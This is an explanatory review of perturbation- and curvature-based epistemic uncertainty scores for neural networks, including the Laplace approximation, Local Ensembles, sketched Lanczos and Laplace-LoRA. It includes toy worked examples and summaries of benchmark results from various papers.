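# Local Sensitivity as a Signal of Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Networks

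## Why might a fragile prediction be an ignorant one?

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that studies how far to trust an individual prediction. A neural network that classifies images labels every picture it receives, including pictures unlike anything in its training set, and its stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether the label is right. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows a classifier that mistook a test photograph for a stone wall with a stated certainty of 88%. One family of methods is designed to detect such gaps in knowledge by disturbing a trained network slightly and measuring how far its prediction moves, which gives a sensitivity score. These methods are local because the small disturbances explore only the immediate surroundings of one trained network.

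Training searches for weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, that fit the training examples. A modern network has so many weights that countless settings fit about equally well. At some inputs, the data constrain the answer enough that all these settings give nearly the same one. At others, the settings give different answers, and the one a user gets depends on accidents such as the random seed. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) calls such a prediction underdetermined. Making small changes to the weights tests some of these alternatives with little computation, since it doesn't require training a new network. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to robotics. It perturbs the weights of a robot's control network and measures how much the proposed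 actions vary, because networks with similar weights should propose similar actions wherever the training data constrain behaviour well.

Fragility is good evidence of ignorance only if the weight changes leave the fit to the training data more or less intact. Weights that no longer fit the data are not an alternative explanation of it, so a prediction that moves under them is weak evidence of ignorance. If a small change moves the prediction while preserving the fit, the data did not determine that prediction. Stability proves less than fragility does, because even when no small change moves a prediction, a quite different network that fits the data just as well may predict something else. A deep ensemble (several networks trained separately on the same data) can find such differences.

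### Ignorance and chance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data itself, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. The usual example is a coin toss, where even a perfect model can only give heads and tails equal probability. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would also give the two answers equal probability, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

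The probability is one half in both cases, but sensitivity might distinguish them. If a model has been fitted to ten thousand tosses, no change that preserves the fit can move its estimate far from one half. A model that was never trained on the word reached one half by accident and could as easily have reached another value. The difference matters most when a system can decline to answer or collect more data, because more data would not make the next coin toss easier to predict.

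The split between chance and ignorance holds only relative to a chosen model of the situation, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict its landing better than chance. Chance also adds to ignorance, because a noisy example carries less information than a clean one. In *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, Nodet and George (2026) trace the prediction variance that a finite training set causes to both noise in the data and locally scarce data.

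More data also doesn't always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which every training example comes from setting A, where the labels are coin flips, while a hidden yes-or-no fact determines the label in setting B. The uncertainty about B is epistemic, and a single example from B would reveal the fact, but no number of further examples from A would reduce that uncertainty.

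Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025) considers a learner whose data have ruled out all but two models, which are certain of opposite answers. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it measures disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it measures how many models remain. Sensitivity scores fit the disagreement definition.

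### One formula behind most of the scores

A neural network turns an input x into outputs through layers of arithmetic governed by its weights, θ. In a classifier, the final layer converts the last hidden vector, h, into the logits, z, which are one raw number per class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give the probabilities p. Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the outputs fit the examples. A gradient lists how fast some quantity changes as each weight, or each component of the input, increases. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction away from the trained weights. A flat direction is one along which the loss hardly changes. The posterior is the probability distribution over weights given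 the training data, and it is wide where the data do little to constrain the weights.

Now let f(x, θ) stand for the outputs, θ* for the trained weights, and δ for a small random change to those weights, with mean zero and covariance M. The covariance matrix records how large the change tends to be in each direction. To first order, the outputs shift by J(x)δ, where J(x) collects the gradient of every output with respect to the weights. The variance of that shift is

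Var[f(x, θ* + δ)] ≈ J(x) M J(x)ᵀ

With several outputs, the right-hand side is a matrix, and *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) sums its diagonal to get a single number. With one output, J is a single gradient g and the expression becomes gᵀMg, which statisticians know as the delta method. Only J depends on the test input. M describes which changes to the weights the training data don't rule out, and J describes which changes affect the prediction. The score is large only when the two overlap.

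A model with two weights, f = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, illustrates this. Its training set has 100 examples, all with the input (1, 1). These examples determine only the sum θ₁ + θ₂. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes no training prediction, so (1, −1) is a flat direction of the training loss. Because the model is linear, J is (x₁, x₂) and the formula is exact. The table gives the variance at the training input and at two new inputs under three choices of M.

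| Choice of M | Input (1, 1), seen in training | Input (1, 0), new | Input (1, −1), new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (isotropic noise) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Projection onto flat directions | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Inverse of (G + αI), with α = 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 2 |

G is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the training-loss Hessian that uses only first derivatives of the network and has no negative curvature. The loss here is half the squared error. The constant α represents a prior belief about the weights and keeps the inverse finite. This inverse is the covariance in the Laplace approximation, which approximates the posterior with a Gaussian. Madras and colleagues instead use the projection, built from the Hessian. Miani and colleagues stress that the two choices are similar, since both put the most variance where the training loss has no curvature.

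Unlike the other matrices, the identity matrix carries no information about the training data, and in the example it gives the familiar input (1, 1) a higher score than the unfamiliar (1, 0). Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, use it because outsiders rarely have the training data of a large language model. It also reduces the score to the squared length of one gradient. *CUPID* (2026) likewise treats a large gradient norm as a sign of missing knowledge. The toy model shows only that the identity matrix isn't guaranteed to work, and whether it works well enough in large networks has to be tested by experiment.

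Methods also differ in what they perturb. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (2019) adds small Gaussian noise to the neurons of an intermediate layer, and other methods add it to the input. The same formula applies, with J now the derivative with respect to the hidden state or the input, and M the covariance of the noise there. The justification is harder to carry over, because a training set defines a posterior over weights but not over the pixels of a test image. Wang and Ji (2024) give a more intuitive justification in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*. They argue that a network that lacks knowledge about an input probably lacks it about nearby inputs too, so a slight shift in the input may change the prediction considerably.

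A final choice is whether to sample or to differentiate. Sampling means running the network once under each of several random disturbances and measuring the spread of the outputs. Differentiating means computing J and applying the formula. The two methods agree for tiny disturbances. For larger ones, sampling also captures the curvature in the network's response that a first-order formula ignores, but it takes more runs and adds some randomness to the score.

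### Two meanings of "flat"

The literature uses "flat" for two properties that have opposite effects on the score. One is flatness of the training loss, which enters the formula through M. Where the training loss is flat, the weights can change without worsening the fit, so M is large and the data don't determine the weights precisely.

Per-input curvature is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, measured at a single test input. Its Gauss-Newton form is Jᵀ H_z J, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights and H_z is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. The curvature is low when the outputs barely respond to changes in the weights, or when the softmax assigns almost all the probability to one class, which makes H_z nearly zero. Researchers treat low curvature as a sign that the input is familiar.

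*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung et al., 2026) provides the evidence. It compares the curvature of the loss on familiar inputs and on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a source unlike the training data. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures curvature in the steepest direction, was about 203 on familiar images, 1,228 on "near" out-of-distribution images, which show comparable objects, and 3,417 on "far" ones, such as digits and textures. The ordering held on all four image collections they tried.

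The same paper also conflates the two meanings. It says that methods based on the Laplace approximation assume the loss is flatter for familiar data than for unfamiliar data. These methods need no such assumption, because they compute curvature once, from the training set, before any test input arrives. In the two-weight model with squared error, the per-input curvature is 2 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), even though the data determine the prediction at (1, 1) and do not constrain the one at (1, −1) at all. The variance argument therefore does not imply low curvature at familiar inputs, although experiments find it in trained classifiers.

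### How researchers test the scores

Researchers cannot observe the true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction, so they test uncertainty scores on tasks where a good score should help. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) derive the ideal score for each of the usual tasks and compare it with the regret, the amount by which a model's expected loss at an input exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Common measures of epistemic uncertainty are estimates of the regret, but computing the regret requires the true label probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues approximate these probabilities using datasets in which many people labelled each image.

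The most common test of an uncertainty score is out-of-distribution detection, which mixes familiar inputs with foreign ones and checks whether the foreign ones score higher. The ideal score for this task is the ratio of the two input densities, which does not depend on labels or on what a model has learned about them. Grünefeld and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that a model must be ignorant about unfamiliar inputs. Far from the boundary of a linear classifier, all plausible boundaries give the same answer, so epistemic uncertainty is low however unfamiliar the input is. A score that is correctly low for such inputs will fail to detect them as out-of-distribution.

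Error prediction checks whether high uncertainty scores are assigned to wrong answers. The ideal score for this task is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because even a model that has perfectly learned the odds of a fair coin is wrong half the time.

In active learning, researchers use the score to choose which unlabelled examples people should label next, then retrain the model and check whether it improves more than with random picks. This tests how much a new label helps across all inputs, and a label for a badly predicted but very rare input may barely help. Paplhám and colleagues selected examples by the true regret itself. On a suite of real-world image datasets, this method's median result was 0.2% or 4% worse than random selection, depending on the kind of training labels. On a dataset of faces and apparent ages, this method beat random selection, but standard scores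 generally did better still.

The ranking of methods therefore depends on the task. For fourteen methods tested on CIFAR-10 images with about fifty human labels each, the ranking by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by near out-of-distribution detection, 0.04 with far detection and 0.18 with active learning, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The correlation with error prediction was 0.96, but mainly because risk and regret order the images almost identically on that dataset. It fell to 0.25 on one of the tree-species datasets, with networks trained on the full spread of human labels. Regret also includes errors from an unsuitable architecture or incomplete training, so it does not measure the effect of missing data alone. Still, a good detection result is best treated as only weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty.

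Papers usually report results for detection and error prediction as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case, such as a foreign input or a wrong answer, above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank the cases backwards. When Grünefeld and colleagues used squared gradient norms to predict which trivia questions four language models had answered wrongly, the average AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Asking the models to judge their own answers gave 0.69.

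An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether they are the right size. It is also unaffected by how rare the positive cases are. A score with an AUROC of 0.9 might, at one threshold, flag 90% of foreign inputs and 10% of familiar ones. If one input in a hundred is foreign, then 10,000 inputs produce 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct.

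## How does the training loss show which predictions are undetermined?

A prediction is undetermined if it depends on the flat directions of the training loss. Two methods use this idea to score each test input. The Laplace approximation weights every direction by the inverse of its curvature. Local Ensembles, by Madras and colleagues, measures only how strongly the prediction depends on the flat directions.

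### From the loss to a variance

*Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) traces the method of approximating integrals behind the Laplace approximation to Pierre-Simon de Laplace in 1774. For neural networks, the derivation in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) starts from Bayes' rule, which says that the posterior probability of a weight setting is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the training labels. The usual losses are negative logarithms of those label probabilities, and the usual penalty on large weights is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior. So the training loss L(θ), penalty included, equals the negative logarithm of the posterior up to a constant, and the trained weights θ* are the most probable ones. Computing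 that constant would require integrating over every possible setting of the weights, which is infeasible for a network of realistic size.

The approximation avoids the integral by replacing the loss near θ* with a quadratic bowl:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. Changing the sign and exponentiating gives

p(θ | data) ≈ constant × exp(−½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*))

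which is a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. It is narrow where the bowl is steep and wide where the bowl is flat. What remains is to carry this spread over from the weights to the prediction. If g is the gradient of a single output at the input x, then for small changes

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

A linear function of a Gaussian variable is itself Gaussian, so the prediction has the variance

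Var[f(x)] ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ g

This is the general formula of the previous section with M = H⁻¹. For a classifier, the formula gives the variances of the logits. To get probabilities, the user can draw many sets of logits from the Gaussian, apply the softmax to each and average the results.

Training rarely ends at an exact minimum, so H can have negative eigenvalues, which would imply negative variances that no Gaussian can have. Using the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix instead avoids this problem. Weber and colleagues point out that, with this matrix and a strictly convex penalty on the weights, the covariance is valid at any weights. The bowl also describes only the neighbourhood of θ*, so weights drawn from the Gaussian can land where the true loss is high. This second weakness is harder to remove, and the next section discusses it.

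A model with two weights makes the formula easy to check by hand. Let f = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with 100 training examples at the input (1, 0), a noise variance of 1 and a prior precision α of 0.1. Precision is the inverse of variance, so each weight has a variance of 10 before training. The loss is quadratic, so the approximation is exact. Each example adds 1 to the curvature along θ₁ and nothing along θ₂, so H is diagonal with entries 100.1 and 0.1. The gradient g equals the input, so the variance of f is 1/100.1, or about 0.01, at (1, 0) and 1/0.1 = 10 at (0, 1). The table shows how these two variances change when one setting changes.

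| Setting | Variance at (1, 0) | Variance at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.01 | 10 |
| 200 examples in place of 100 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Noise variance 4 in place of 1 | 0.04 | 10 |
| Prior precision 0.01 in place of 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Isotropic noise of variance 1 in place of H⁻¹ | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 0) the variance falls as examples accumulate and rises with the noise in their labels. At (0, 1) it is still 10, the prior variance, because training does not change it. A different α would have given a different number from the same data. The ranking of the two inputs is therefore much better founded than the size of the larger score, but isotropic noise does not preserve even the ranking.

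Rodemann and colleagues derive a similar quantity in a different way. They add the model's own prediction at a new input to the training set, as if it were a real observation, and calculate how much the fit and the curvature change. In the two-weight model, the weights don't change because the added point already lies on the model's prediction, but the determinant of H grows by the factor 1 + gᵀH⁻¹g, which is 1.01 at (1, 0) and 11 at (0, 1). So a large variance means that one more observation there would constrain the weights a lot, which is close to the definition of epistemic uncertainty. Their method needs no random draws, and across simulated and real regression tasks they found it better calibrated than the classical Laplace approximation.

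### Local Ensembles

Madras and colleagues do without a prior or a posterior. They take the eigenvectors of H, which are the separate directions of curvature, and sort them by the size of their eigenvalues, which say how strong the curvature is. The first m directions count as steep and all the others as flat. The score is the length of whatever part of the prediction's gradient lies in the flat directions:

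E_m(x) = ‖(I − U_m U_mᵀ) g‖

The columns of U_m are the m steepest eigenvectors. Finding and subtracting these is much easier than listing the flat ones, because iterative algorithms converge on large eigenvalues first and a network can have millions of flat directions. If we add random noise of equal size to the weights along every flat direction, the prediction's standard deviation is proportional to E_m, to first order. In the two-weight example with m = 1, the score is 0 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1).

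The noise in this argument is hypothetical, so the argument doesn't establish that the score predicts how much separately trained networks differ. Madras and colleagues tested this by training 20 networks on the same data with different random seeds. At each test input, they compared the score, averaged over the 20 networks, with the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. The correlation was 0.76 for Boston house prices, 0.50 for the progression of diabetes, 0.76 for the age of abalone and 0.87 for the quality of wine. They attribute the weak result for diabetes to noisier data. These results are good evidence that the flat directions around one solution reflect the differences between separately trained ones, at least for small networks on tabular data. But they somewhat overstate how well the method works in practice, because a user with one network can't average the score over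 20.

In a toy test, the same authors fitted 20 tiny networks to a noisy sine curve with examples between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2, then tested them on inputs from −3 to 4. The networks' predictions differed widely below −1 and above 2, but agreed more between 0 and 1, where the data on both sides constrain a smooth curve. For one of these networks, removing two eigenvectors gave an AUROC above 0.9 for telling inputs outside the training ranges from those inside, and removing ten worked best.

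A harder test used inputs whose individual values were all familiar from training. Madras and colleagues added a new feature to a table of data, computed as a fixed mixture of two existing ones. Training on this table doesn't determine whether a network should rely on the new feature or on the original two. At test time, they drew the new feature separately, so it no longer matched the mixture. The score detected these inputs better than the distance to the nearest training example did, whether they measured distance between inputs or between hidden activations.

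The results on photographs were mixed. Madras and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise men using only pictures in which every man wore eyeglasses and no woman did. It was wrong on 98% of pictures that broke this pattern, so it had evidently learned to detect eyeglasses. The score based on the gradient of the loss separated these pictures from the others with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the classifier's lack of confidence. When the label was "attractive", the same score fell to 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A version based on the gradient of the prediction scored only 0.36 on the first task, and did best only when the label was "attractive" and the misleading feature was a hat, at 0.58. No version was best on every task, and Madras and colleagues suspect that some of their networks were not close enough to a minimum.

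The choice of m is part of the difficulty. If m is too small, some steep directions count as flat, and the score rises for predictions that the data do determine. If it's too large, the method discards flat directions and misses predictions that the data leave open. For the photograph classifiers, which had 1.37 million weights, the method removed 3,000 directions. Removing more improved the results on two of the four tasks but not reliably on the others. In an active-learning experiment on small images, ten eigenvectors were enough to beat random selection, and using more didn't improve the results further.

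A good m exists only if a visible gap separates the eigenvalues into two groups. Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits*, found such a gap in a quantum circuit with adjustable settings. With m set to 6, the score had a correlation of 0.86 with the spread of 20 trained circuits on a small flower-classification task, so the idea evidently isn't tied to neural networks. In large neural networks the eigenvalues often shrink gradually, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

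### A hard cut-off and a soft one

Madras and colleagues object to methods that invert the Hessian, the Laplace approximation among them. Their point is clearest when both scores appear as sums over the eigenvectors v_j and eigenvalues λ_j of H:

Laplace: Σ (v_jᵀg)² / λ_j, over all directions

Local Ensembles (squared): Σ (v_jᵀg)², over the flat directions only

Inverting the matrix gives a direction with an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸ a hundred times the weight of one with 10⁻⁶, although the difference between them may be only numerical error. A matrix with such a wide range of eigenvalues is ill-conditioned, and its inverse is unreliable. People usually treat this as a numerical problem, but Madras and colleagues take the near-zero eigenvalues as the sign that predictions are undetermined, and argue that a method should use them without dividing by them.

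The objection is sound for the bare inverse, but the prior takes away most of its force. Miani and colleagues write the two covariances side by side, using the Gauss-Newton matrix G in place of the Hessian. The Laplace approximation gives each direction the weight 1/(λ_j + α), and Local Ensembles give it a weight of 1 if λ_j is zero and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the Laplace weight by α changes no ranking and makes the comparison easier:

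α / (λ_j + α)

This weight has a maximum of 1, for a perfectly flat direction, and approaches 0 when λ_j is much larger than α. With α = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 100 gets a weight of about 0.001 and an eigenvalue of 0.1 gets one half. The Laplace approximation is in effect a soft version of Local Ensembles, with α instead of m controlling how much each direction counts. As α shrinks towards zero, the two rankings become the same.

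Miani and colleagues compared the Laplace version with Local Ensembles on ten detection tasks, using networks of up to 4 million weights, and the average AUROCs agreed to two decimals on all ten. This was partly because a tight memory limit left room for only a few eigenvectors, so each score was little more than the squared length of the gradient after removing the same few components. The Laplace version has one advantage, which is that its output is a variance in the units of the prediction. A user can combine this with the noise variance, whereas Local Ensembles only rank inputs.

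### Making the matrix affordable

For a network with p weights, H has p × p entries. With 200 million weights, that is 4 × 10¹⁶ entries, or about 160 petabytes at four bytes each. Every practical method therefore uses a simplified matrix, and the simplification determines which flat directions remain.

The option that takes the least computation keeps only the diagonal of H, which gives the curvature along each weight separately. This loses nothing in the example above, where H is already diagonal, but it makes the score useless in the previous section's example. There, all 100 examples had the input (1, 1), and the flat direction was (1, −1), a trade-off between the two weights that the diagonal doesn't capture. With α = 1, the diagonal gives a variance of 0.02 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), while the full matrix gives 0.01 and 2.

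Another option treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. In a regression network with one output and a noise variance of 1, the gradient with respect to those weights is the last hidden vector h, and the score becomes

hᵀ (Σ h_n h_nᵀ + αI)⁻¹ h

where the sum runs over the training examples. It is large when h points in a direction that was rare during training. The earlier layers count as certain, so if they map a strange input to an ordinary h, the score stays low.

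Even this restricted version can track what a network has learned. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, applied it to a six-layer transformer, the architecture used in language models. The transformer had to infer a hidden rule of modular arithmetic from examples in its input. Epistemic uncertainty was high when training had covered few rules and dropped sharply at 256 and 512 rules, where the model began to handle rules it had never seen. Observing the drop required no test labels. Random errors in the examples also raised the measured epistemic uncertainty. These errors don't change the posterior over the weights, so they can affect the measurement only through the part of the formula that depends on the input.

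Kronecker factoring keeps more of the structure. For a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that matrix is the outer product of a and the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The layer's block of the curvature matrix is therefore an average of products of two smaller matrices, one built from each vector. Kronecker-factored curvature, or KFAC, replaces this average of products with the product of the two averages. For a layer with 11,008 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 138 million. However, KFAC ignores all interaction between layers and any statistical dependence between the two vectors.

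Weber and colleagues compared several of these choices on a small network that learned a sine wave, using the negative log-likelihood, which penalises giving low probability to what happened. When they tuned the prior and the noise level directly on this penalty, the last-layer version scored 0.45, a low-rank version 0.50, the full matrix 0.51 and the diagonal 2.58. When they instead chose the prior by a grid search on the marginal likelihood, a common Bayesian criterion, the diagonal did best at 0.77 and the last-layer version worst at 1.53. On this evidence, the choice of prior matters as much as the choice of matrix, and almost any version can come out best in a comparison that sets the prior in only one way.

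Low-rank methods keep the k eigenvectors with the highest curvature and treat all other directions as flat. This suits neural networks because the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix decay roughly exponentially, so a few directions hold most of the curvature. Madras et al. and Miani et al. both find these directions with the Lanczos algorithm, which starts from a random vector and multiplies it repeatedly by the matrix, each time keeping only the part perpendicular to the earlier vectors. The algorithm doesn't need the full matrix, only matrix-vector products, each of which takes about as much compute as two backward passes through the network. Rounding errors soon make the vectors lose their perpendicularity. The standard fix is to make each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones again, which requires storing k vectors of length p.

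Miani and colleagues remove this burden by sketching, a form of random compression. Their sketch flips the signs of a vector's entries at random, applies a Fourier transform and keeps s of the resulting numbers. With high probability, this preserves lengths and angles up to a small error ε. The algorithm compresses each Lanczos vector as soon as it appears, discards the original and restores the right angles among the short vectors at the end. Miani and colleagues prove that this order of operations gives nearly the same result as restoring the right angles first and compressing afterwards. For a test input with Jacobian J, the score is

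‖J‖² − ‖U_Sᵀ S Jᵀ‖²

where S is the sketch and U_S holds the short vectors. The subtracted term is the share of the gradient that lies in steep directions.

Preparation stores at most 4p + s(k + 1) numbers, while the standard method stores at least kp. For a network with 4 million weights, 1,000 eigenvectors and sketches of length 10,000, this is 26 million numbers instead of 4 billion. The required s grows in proportion to k and the number of outputs, with 1/ε², and only logarithmically with p. Memory for the compressed vectors therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of weights. The paper's abstract describes total memory use this way, but the total also includes the 4p term, which is equivalent to four copies of the network.

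Miani and colleagues tested the method by giving every competing method the same amount of memory, enough to store three copies of the weights. The table lists AUROCs for distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

| Network size | Familiar / foreign inputs | Sketched Lanczos | Low-rank Laplace, Local Ensembles | Diagonal Laplace | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 weights | Digits / clothing | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
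| 40,000 | Clothing / digits | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 200,000 | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 200,000 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 4 million | Faces / food | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 4 million | Faces / withheld classes of faces | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Sketching helps in most rows because it leaves memory for more eigenvectors. The deep ensemble does worse as the networks grow, but the memory limit allowed it only three members, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger ensembles. The first row is troubling because a small network trained on digits gave clothing lower scores than digits, and the crude diagonal version, which fails in the two-weight example with a trade-off, did very well. On an image classifier with 200 million weights, the sketched score ranged from 0.37 for photographs of odometers to 0.83 for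 volcanoes, both classes that Miani and colleagues had withheld from training. A later section discusses why detection can fail this badly, since the question applies to unfamiliar inputs in general.

### Laplace approximations on large models

With billions of weights, even the low-rank versions take a lot of computation, so researchers apply the Laplace approximation to a small part of the model. In language models, that part is usually an adapter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a layer's original weights and learns a correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. Laplace-LoRA, which Adam Yang and colleagues introduced, fine-tunes the adapter in the normal way and then fits a Gaussian to its weights with Kronecker-factored curvature. It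 assumes the frozen weights have no variance, so the score can reflect only what the fine-tuning examples leave undetermined, not gaps in the original training data.

The method still requires a lot of memory and computation. According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), the Kronecker factors take up so much memory that Yang and colleagues had to compress them further, and every test input requires a backward pass through the model. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same curvature approximations to a diffusion language model, at a fixed checkpoint and without adapters. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) uses a less demanding design, a diagonal Laplace approximation on the classification head of BERT, a small language model. When the model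 could decline to answer the questions it was least confident about, its accuracy on the rest was only slightly higher with the approximation than without.

In the broadest independent test of Laplace-LoRA, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared it with eight other Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods on Qwen3 models, including text models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Laplace-LoRA's results were inconsistent from one dataset to the next, and its memory use grew far faster with model size than that of any other method. It needs no repeated sampling through the network, but it was still slower than the plain fine-tuned model.

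Samplawski and colleagues also question the standard test of such methods, which is to fine-tune on multiple-choice questions and measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. On one popular set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so there was little to learn from the examples. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, was competitive with recent Bayesian methods in this kind of test, even though it applies the same constant to every input, whether or not the training data cover that input. A method can therefore do well on calibration without measuring epistemic uncertainty.

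Active learning is a better test because the uncertainty decides which examples the model sees next. Samplawski and colleagues trained a model to match graphs with equations, starting from 10 labelled examples and adding 10 per round. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA achieved a better negative log-likelihood than the non-Bayesian ones. The team suspects that so few examples give Laplace-LoRA a poor estimate of the curvature. If that's right, the method is weakest where missing data matter most. Laplace-LoRA did better when the team added heavy noise to medical images. It became much less certain, while the plain model stayed confident in its wrong answers. Temperature scaling also made the model much less certain.

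The Gaussian can also be placed over weights in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh et al., 2025) applies a Kronecker-factored, low-rank Laplace approximation to the second weight matrix of each expert and keeps the router fixed. Only the experts that the router selects contribute to the variance. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) models uncertainty in the router, but uses dropout, ensembles and other techniques instead of a Laplace approximation.

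Dialameh and colleagues report large gains in calibration. On a small set of commonsense questions, their method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 31.2 percentage points to 3.1 for a Qwen model, compared with 5.2 for Laplace-LoRA and 24.7 for a deep ensemble. Accuracy barely changed. For a DeepSeek model, the gap on the same questions fell from 32.6 to 2.5. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the DeepSeek model's gap was 11.5 points with the method and 10.1 without it, even though the paper claims the best calibration on all benchmarks for that model. The results tables also don't include temperature scaling, so much of the improvement could come from lowering confidence on all questions alike.

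Dialameh and colleagues tested the approximation with a quarter of the layers left out at a time. Leaving out the first quarter raised the Qwen model's gap on a set of science questions from 5.8 to 13.5 points, while leaving out the last quarter raised it only to 6.6. In this model, most of the useful variance came from early layers, which a last-layer approximation treats as certain.

The third case is diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures over many small steps and sometimes produce bad ones. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Jazbec, Wong-Toi et al., 2025) fits a diagonal Laplace approximation to the last layer and draws five sets of weights from it. The model generates one picture with each set, starting from the same noise. A pretrained image encoder, CLIP, then converts the pictures into vectors that represent their content, and the spread of these vectors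 is the uncertainty score.

Jazbec and colleagues kept the 10,000 pictures with the lowest scores out of 12,000 generated ones. They judged the selection by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for better ones. For one model, the distance was 7.89, compared with 9.46 for a random selection and 9.16 for BayesDiff, an earlier method with the same kind of posterior. BayesDiff measures variance in the pixels, and its scores mostly reflected how cluttered the background was. Jazbec and colleagues' own score had the same fault when they measured it in pixels. Their posterior was no better than BayesDiff's, and the improvement came largely from measuring the spread in a space where distance reflects differences in content.

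Generating five extra pictures increases the network evaluations per image from 50 to 300. With one extra picture and half the steps, the total is 75. On a second model, this reduced version had a distance of 10.36, compared with 10.14 for the full method and 11.31 for random selection. The filter also reduces variety, because some kinds of object tend to score higher and it removes them more often.

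## Is a flat minimum a sign of knowledge or of ignorance?

Under the Laplace approximation, a flat training loss means that the data leave the weights, and perhaps the predictions, undetermined. But researchers who study generalisation, or why networks do well on examples they never trained on, have long treated flatness as a good sign. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces this view to a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The argument is that if the loss barely changes across a wide region, a few digits per weight are enough to describe the network, and a network with a short description is less likely to have memorised chance features of its training set.

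Researchers usually compare minima by their sharpness, the opposite of flatness. Two common measures are the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the Hessian's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. Another is the largest rise in the loss from any weight change of length ε or less. For small ε, this rise is about ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue.

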